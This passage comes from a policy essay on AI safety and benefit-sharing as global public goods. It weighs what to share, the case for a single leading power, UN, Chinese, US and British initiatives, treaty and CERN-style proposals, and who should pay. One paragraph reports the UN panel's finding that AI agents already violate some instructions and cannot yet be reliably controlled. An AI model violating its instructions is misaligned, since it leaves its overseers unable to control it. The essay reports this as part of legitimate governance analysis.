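Some kinds of sharing leave recipients weaker because the supplier can withdraw access they have come to depend on. Dennis and colleagues also worry about contracts that forbid recipients to build competing models or require them to use the supplier's cloud computing. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect rivalry between the United States and China to deepen this dependence. They note that the UN also called for space exploration to benefit everyone, yet poorer countries still lag in using space technology.

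Dependence on a supplier has some benefit for safety, because a supplier that can switch off a model can stop a terrorist from using it. But the supplier can also threaten to switch the model off when a government criticises the supplier's safety record. An independent body could decide when a supplier may withdraw access, and allow immediate withdrawal only in an emergency.

### Would one careful leader be safer?

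People who want one country to keep its lead reject the idea that power should be spread widely. As in the race model, a leader that is far ahead can take the time to be careful. Fewer advanced projects also means fewer places where an accident could happen or thieves could steal a model.

On this view, countries should share benefits to protect the lead. Justen describes how the United States could offer rivals defensive AI tools if they agreed to stop their most dangerous work. It could also offer money and military protection to allies such as Taiwan, which would help keep the United States supplied with chips and enforce export controls.

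A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to be careful. Companies in the leading country compete with one another, so a national lead over China doesn't automatically give any of them time to slow down. Justen accepts that an American project might keep racing until its safety work had fallen behind its AI's abilities. Rivals also have to tolerate being behind. If they expect the leader to dominate them, they may take greater risks to catch up, or attack before the lead becomes decisive.

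The more basic problem is that if the leader succeeds, a few people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Outsiders would have to hope that they and their successors used it well. If they didn't, the result could be a locked-in dictatorship. A large lead can thus make an accident less likely but a lasting abuse of power more likely, and nobody has good enough estimates of either risk to say which effect is greater.

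Belfield proposes a compromise in which the United States and its allies train the largest models together, in partnership with companies. This would keep the number of projects small while making it harder for any one government or company to misuse the results. But Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the final stage, and most poor countries would have no vote. The alliance could still limit who builds the most dangerous systems without keeping sole control over them or all of the profits. It could let outsiders inspect its work, and it could sign binding contracts to share the proceeds before it knew how large they would be.

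### Which benefits are safest to share?

Some benefits can reach many people without making AI much more dangerous, while others involve a difficult trade-off:

| What to share | How widely people could benefit | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak detection, software repair and similar defences | Very widely, if recipients can act on the results | Mostly good, because attacks and epidemics cross borders |
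| Money, under a binding contract | Very widely, especially among poor people | Good if rivals believe the promise, and little risk of misuse |
| AI for a single task, such as farming or teaching | Widely, where people have electricity and internet access | Little effect either way |
| Monitored access to general-purpose models | Widely, where people have internet access | Limits misuse but makes recipients dependent |
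| Chips, with inspections | Mainly in countries with enough engineers and electricity | Rewards cooperation, but large amounts could create new competitors |
| The most powerful models, without restrictions | Widely, if users can afford to run them | Spreads power, but nobody can reverse the spread of dangerous abilities |

Defensive tools and money are the best things to share on both counts. Sharing money requires a contract that outsiders can enforce, and money is unlikely to persuade a superpower to give up a race that it thinks will decide its security. It is still a good way to help people in countries that aren't racing. AI for single tasks is also safe to share, though the case for sharing it is based on its direct benefits.

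Sharing chips requires more care. Small regional pools of chips pose little danger, but only countries that accept inspections should receive enough chips to train a leading model. For the most powerful models, monitored access is safer than unrestricted release, but recipients need some protection against losing that access.

Most of the help that poor people need from AI therefore involves little danger. The conflict between fairness and safety is much harder to avoid when governments want full independence in AI, which would require the chips and models that are riskiest to share.

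## What have governments and international bodies set up so far?

Plans to share AI's benefits or pay for safety research need institutions to carry them out. By December 2026, the UN had a scientific panel and a global forum on AI, China had founded an international organisation in Shanghai, and the United States had gathered its partners in a supply-chain initiative called Pax Silica. Governments can use these bodies to study AI, discuss it or help one another obtain it, but they haven't publicly given any of the bodies the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

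| Body | Members | Role | Money | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assesses evidence on civilian AI | Donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; its report gives no amounts | A preliminary report and a November brief |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN countries, joined by companies, researchers and campaigners | Discusses civilian AI | No secured funds for poor countries to attend in 2027, according to Zambia | One meeting and a summary |
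| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, including China and Russia | Promotes cooperation on AI | No budget in state media's reports of the founding | A founding agreement |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the United States and the European Union | Coordinates supplies of chips and minerals | Three US grants planned, of $1 million to $50 million each | Joint declarations and a planned trial at Panama's ports |

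### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and eight members come from African countries. All members serve for three years as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

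The panel summarises existing research, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and the General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's work. Leaving out military AI is a large gap, because fear of a rival's military AI is one of the main reasons governments might race to develop AI.

The panel published its findings in July, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It warned that AI could lead to catastrophe if its abilities keep improving faster than methods for managing the risks. It found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI agents already violate some instructions. Other findings concern who is able to respond:

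- The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.
- Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.
- Governments and companies use more than 40 types of law, code and standard to govern AI, but they rarely measure whether these work.

The last finding leaves anyone who wants governments to spend more on safety with little evidence about which measures would reduce the danger. The panel plans to study this in a later brief.

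The panel also gives an example of why access to AI isn't always a benefit. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. Machine translation into the language has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. A clinic that received such a tool for free could harm its patients by using it.

Governments face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". If they wait for firm evidence of a danger, they may act too late, but if they act early, they may choose the wrong measure. The panel cited a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, but by November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

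Agreement among experts from countries as hostile to each other as Iran and Israel carries some weight, although no member had to endorse every point. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Leaving out recommendations makes it easier for Washington and Beijing to accept the findings, but also to ignore them.

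### The UN dialogue

The panel presents its work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created at the same time. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations. IT-Online reported that Tammsaar, its co-chair, had hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where countries signed the UN Charter. The meeting produced a summary by the co-chairs but no binding rules.

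In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is unsurprising, because most governments have no leading AI company to regulate but could gain a lot from chips, data and training. Supporters of global safety research therefore can't assume that a UN majority shares their priorities.

Governments were divided over human rights too. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes that the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted to base AI governance on human rights law. Wider access to AI, along with the ability to govern it, came up most often and seemed most likely to produce commitments, but an authoritarian government could welcome more computing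 power while refusing to discuss surveillance.

The co-chairs' summary went beyond access and stressed that developing countries need the capacity to build, shape and govern AI themselves, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Some practical help is coming through a UN-supported training network, for which more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports.

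Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) sees the most promise in technical cooperation. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which could include common definitions, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. A Kenyan company could then test a medical chatbot once and use the results in several countries. Common definitions are a public good in the strict sense.

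Chatham House accepts that the dialogue cannot bind the United States or China. The dialogue's future is also uncertain, since the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The General Assembly set up the dialogue by consensus, but that consensus soon weakened. On 25 November 2026, one of its committees approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, and the European Union called it an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural objections, so voting against the draft didn't necessarily mean opposing UN work on AI. Zambia abstained, partly because poor countries had no secured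 funding to take part in the next dialogue.

### China's "international public good"

President Xi Jinping says AI should be an international public good that benefits all humanity. That sentence is the title of an article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, by Wang, Yu and Liu (2026), *人工智能应该是造福全人类的国际公共产品*. Their examples show how broadly China uses the term:

- Chinese open-source models, which people have downloaded more than 10 billion times
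- a 60-megawatt AI computing centre in Kuala Lumpur that uses Chinese technology
- a laboratory for AI in farming, run with Pakistan
- a Chinese company's drone inspections for a wind-power operator in Brazil
- a 15-day course at a Chinese hospital for 21 trainees from five countries
- China's own AI regulations, as a model for developing countries

Only the models and the regulations come close to the economic definition of a public good, since anyone can copy them. The computing centre is a private good. In this usage, "international public good" means roughly anything useful that China supplies to other countries.

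The term serves China's interests. Exports and training win customers and allies. If AI belongs to everyone, American restrictions on chip sales also look like hoarding. Wang and colleagues say Westerners treat data as oil to be seized, while China treats it as water that should flow. China is short of the best chips but strong in open models, so it has an obvious reason to prefer that comparison. Still, a hospital in Kenya can benefit from a free Chinese model whatever China's motives for releasing it.

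China's main institutional project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the countries that signed its founding agreement on 16 July. WAICO will be an independent organisation based in Shanghai that aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi describes it as a response to the Global South, and Guterres calls it a "natural development" of a plan that Xi announced in 2023.

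Experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were less impressed. They pointed out that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it was mostly for show. They also thought China had done more to help other countries build their own AI by releasing open models than through diplomacy. WAICO was founded less than six months ago, so it would be unfair to expect many results yet. But to provide public goods in the economic sense, it would have to give non-members free use of any safety tests or research it produces.

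### The United States and Pax Silica

The US government describes AI's benefits mainly in terms of economic growth. In Geneva, a White House adviser spoke about encouraging AI use, growing the economy and protecting liberty. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Earlier that month, he had told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

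A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any compulsory licence. The scheme might catch some dangerous abilities, but a company that is behind its competitors can decline, and it may be the one that most needs checking.

Abroad, the United States promotes its technology through Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. At a summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The main benefit for partners is supposed to be reliable access to American technology, while the United States gets sales, allies and a supply chain that China can't cut.

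Tanner and colleagues report doubts about what Pax Silica offers its members, since it has no public plan and little money for its ambitions. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories also wanted reassurance that they would keep access to the best American models. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, which suggests smaller countries may do better by bargaining with both powers than by choosing one.

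### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

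The proposal gives more weight to safety than the Chinese and American ones do, and treats it as something countries should provide together. This approach also serves Britain's national interest. Britain can't match the United States or China in computing power, but Chatham House credits it with a strong base in safety research and good contacts with both countries. An agreement on independent testing would make its safety expertise more valuable.

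The G20 includes both leading AI powers, which makes it a better place than WAICO or Pax Silica to discuss a race between them. But its declarations aren't binding, and because it works by consensus, a US government that opposes robust regulation could easily weaken the text. Most poor countries would be absent, though the African Union is a member. Business Quarter reported that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Other governments may ask why they should accept independent checks that Britain hasn't yet made compulsory at home.

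### A framework convention

A treaty could go further than any of these arrangements. In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges. In a framework convention, countries first agree on general aims and regular meetings, then add detailed rules in separate agreements called protocols. This one would cover sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks, and giving people everywhere a legitimate say in decisions about AI.

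Countries protected the ozone layer this way. The 1985 Vienna Convention didn't require anyone to cut production of harmful chemicals, but it created a process that led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. An AI convention could start with incident reporting and leave harder questions, such as limits on the most powerful systems, until countries trust one another more. The UN panel could supply the scientific evidence. Countries could also join a protocol on safety without accepting one on sharing profits.

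The main objection is that AI moves too fast for this approach. Even the ozone agreements took two years to get from general aims to actual cuts. If AI agents kept improving at the rate the panel cited, the length of the software tasks they could complete would grow about 11- to 64-fold in that time. Countries signed the climate convention in 1992, but the first protocol with binding targets took effect only in 2005.

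Supporters can reply that a few countries could negotiate an urgent protocol while the rest worked on the convention. This could work for a rule that mainly concerns the United States and China. But both would have to want an agreement, and they could use a weak convention to claim progress without changing anything.

In 2024 the Council of Europe opened a treaty for signature, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence and has no system for sharing AI's benefits, so it would do little about an AI race between great powers.

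### A CERN for AI

Governments could also do some of the research themselves. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 European members. Each country contributes according to its national income, and together they pay for machines that none would build alone. CERN's founding convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public, so they become a global public good.

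People have proposed two quite different versions of this for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an international project that would work only on safety, giving leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models. The more ambitious version is a laboratory that would build the most advanced systems itself and might be the only place allowed to do so.

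The case for the safety laboratory is strong. Finding a reliable way to control powerful AI is a best-shot problem, so one well-funded team may achieve more than 20 small ones. Independent researchers also struggle to pay for the experiments they need, and most countries can't assess the leading models alone. A joint laboratory could train people from those countries and let them check companies' claims directly.

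CERN's rule on openness causes the main difficulty. Some AI safety research, unlike the mass of a particle, might help a rival win a war if it were published. The laboratory could publish its safer work and share the rest selectively, but its members would then have to agree on who should receive the unpublished research. That would be hard if they included both the United States and China.

CERN approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994 and switched it on in 2008. AI chips would be obsolete well within 14 years, so an AI laboratory would do better to rent computing power than to spend years building its own. Its members would also have to pay enough to attract researchers from AI companies without leaving those companies short of safety staff.

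A laboratory that builds advanced AI is much harder to justify than one that works on safety. It would add another competitor to the race unless governments stopped everyone else from building such systems, and if they did, whoever controlled the laboratory would have extraordinary power. A safety laboratory would avoid both risks, even if it made mistakes.

### Political objections to the term

Calling AI safety a global public good can blur who is responsible for the danger. Economists usually think a factory that poisons a river should stop or pay for the damage, not that everyone downstream should share the cost of clean water because they all benefit. A few companies in a few countries create most of the risk from frontier AI, so a fund that collected money from Zambia to make those companies' products safer would look very unfair.

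Governments adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. Under this principle, every country shares the duty to protect the environment, but those that caused more of the damage and have more money must do more. Applied to AI, it might mean that every country reports serious incidents, while only countries with leading developers have to inspect those developers and pay most of the costs.

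How much each country owes would depend heavily on the formula. Suppose countries want to raise $10 billion a year for safety research. If they paid in proportion to national income, the United States would owe about $2.5 billion, since it produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. If they paid in proportion to the computing power the panel counted in each country, the United States would owe $7.5 billion, China $1.5 billion, and all other countries together $1 billion.

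The second formula fits responsibility for the risk much better, but the country with the largest bill could refuse to pay it. The United States similarly never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets only for richer countries. If an AI agreement also divided countries into "developed" and "developing", China could claim the lighter duties despite being one of the two leading AI powers. It would be better to base duties on what a country's developers can build. Governments could also charge AI companies directly, so that taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for risks that shareholders profit from.

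Another objection is that the economic language makes injustice look like a technical fault in the market. Samuelson's condition counts only what people would pay. Tigrinya speakers have little money, so a fund that followed this rule strictly would fix a minor nuisance for rich users before it fixed the mistranslation of "antibiotics" as "insecticides". The rule also doesn't take into account whether poor countries lack chips because of unfair trade rules or a rival's export controls. Help can then look like generosity, as Forst warns about aid.

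This is a good reason not to use the economic definition as a complete theory of what governments should do, but not a reason to give it up. Free-riding would still be a problem in a perfectly just world, and someone who denies owing anything to foreigners may still agree to pay for research that protects everyone. A fund can use the economic argument to raise money and a principle of fairness to decide who pays and who gets help first.

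The most serious political worry is that powerful countries will supply the global public goods and therefore write the rules. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in the 1970s that the world economy needs a leading country to provide stability. But that country also chooses what kind of stability to provide. If American companies write the standard safety tests, they may miss harms in languages their staff don't speak. If China trains other countries' regulators, those regulators may learn to treat criticism of the government as a safety problem.

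Supporters of the public-goods approach can reply that these powers will write rules anyway, and that if they claim to act for all humanity, others can hold them to that standard. That is true, but the standard doesn't help much if no one can enforce it. Smaller countries could gain some bargaining power by buying AI as a group or by refusing to adopt tests they had no part in designing. They also need to take part in the talks, and donors could pay for poorer countries' delegates to attend the New York dialogue in 2027 at a tiny fraction of the cost of the proposed Global Fund on AI.
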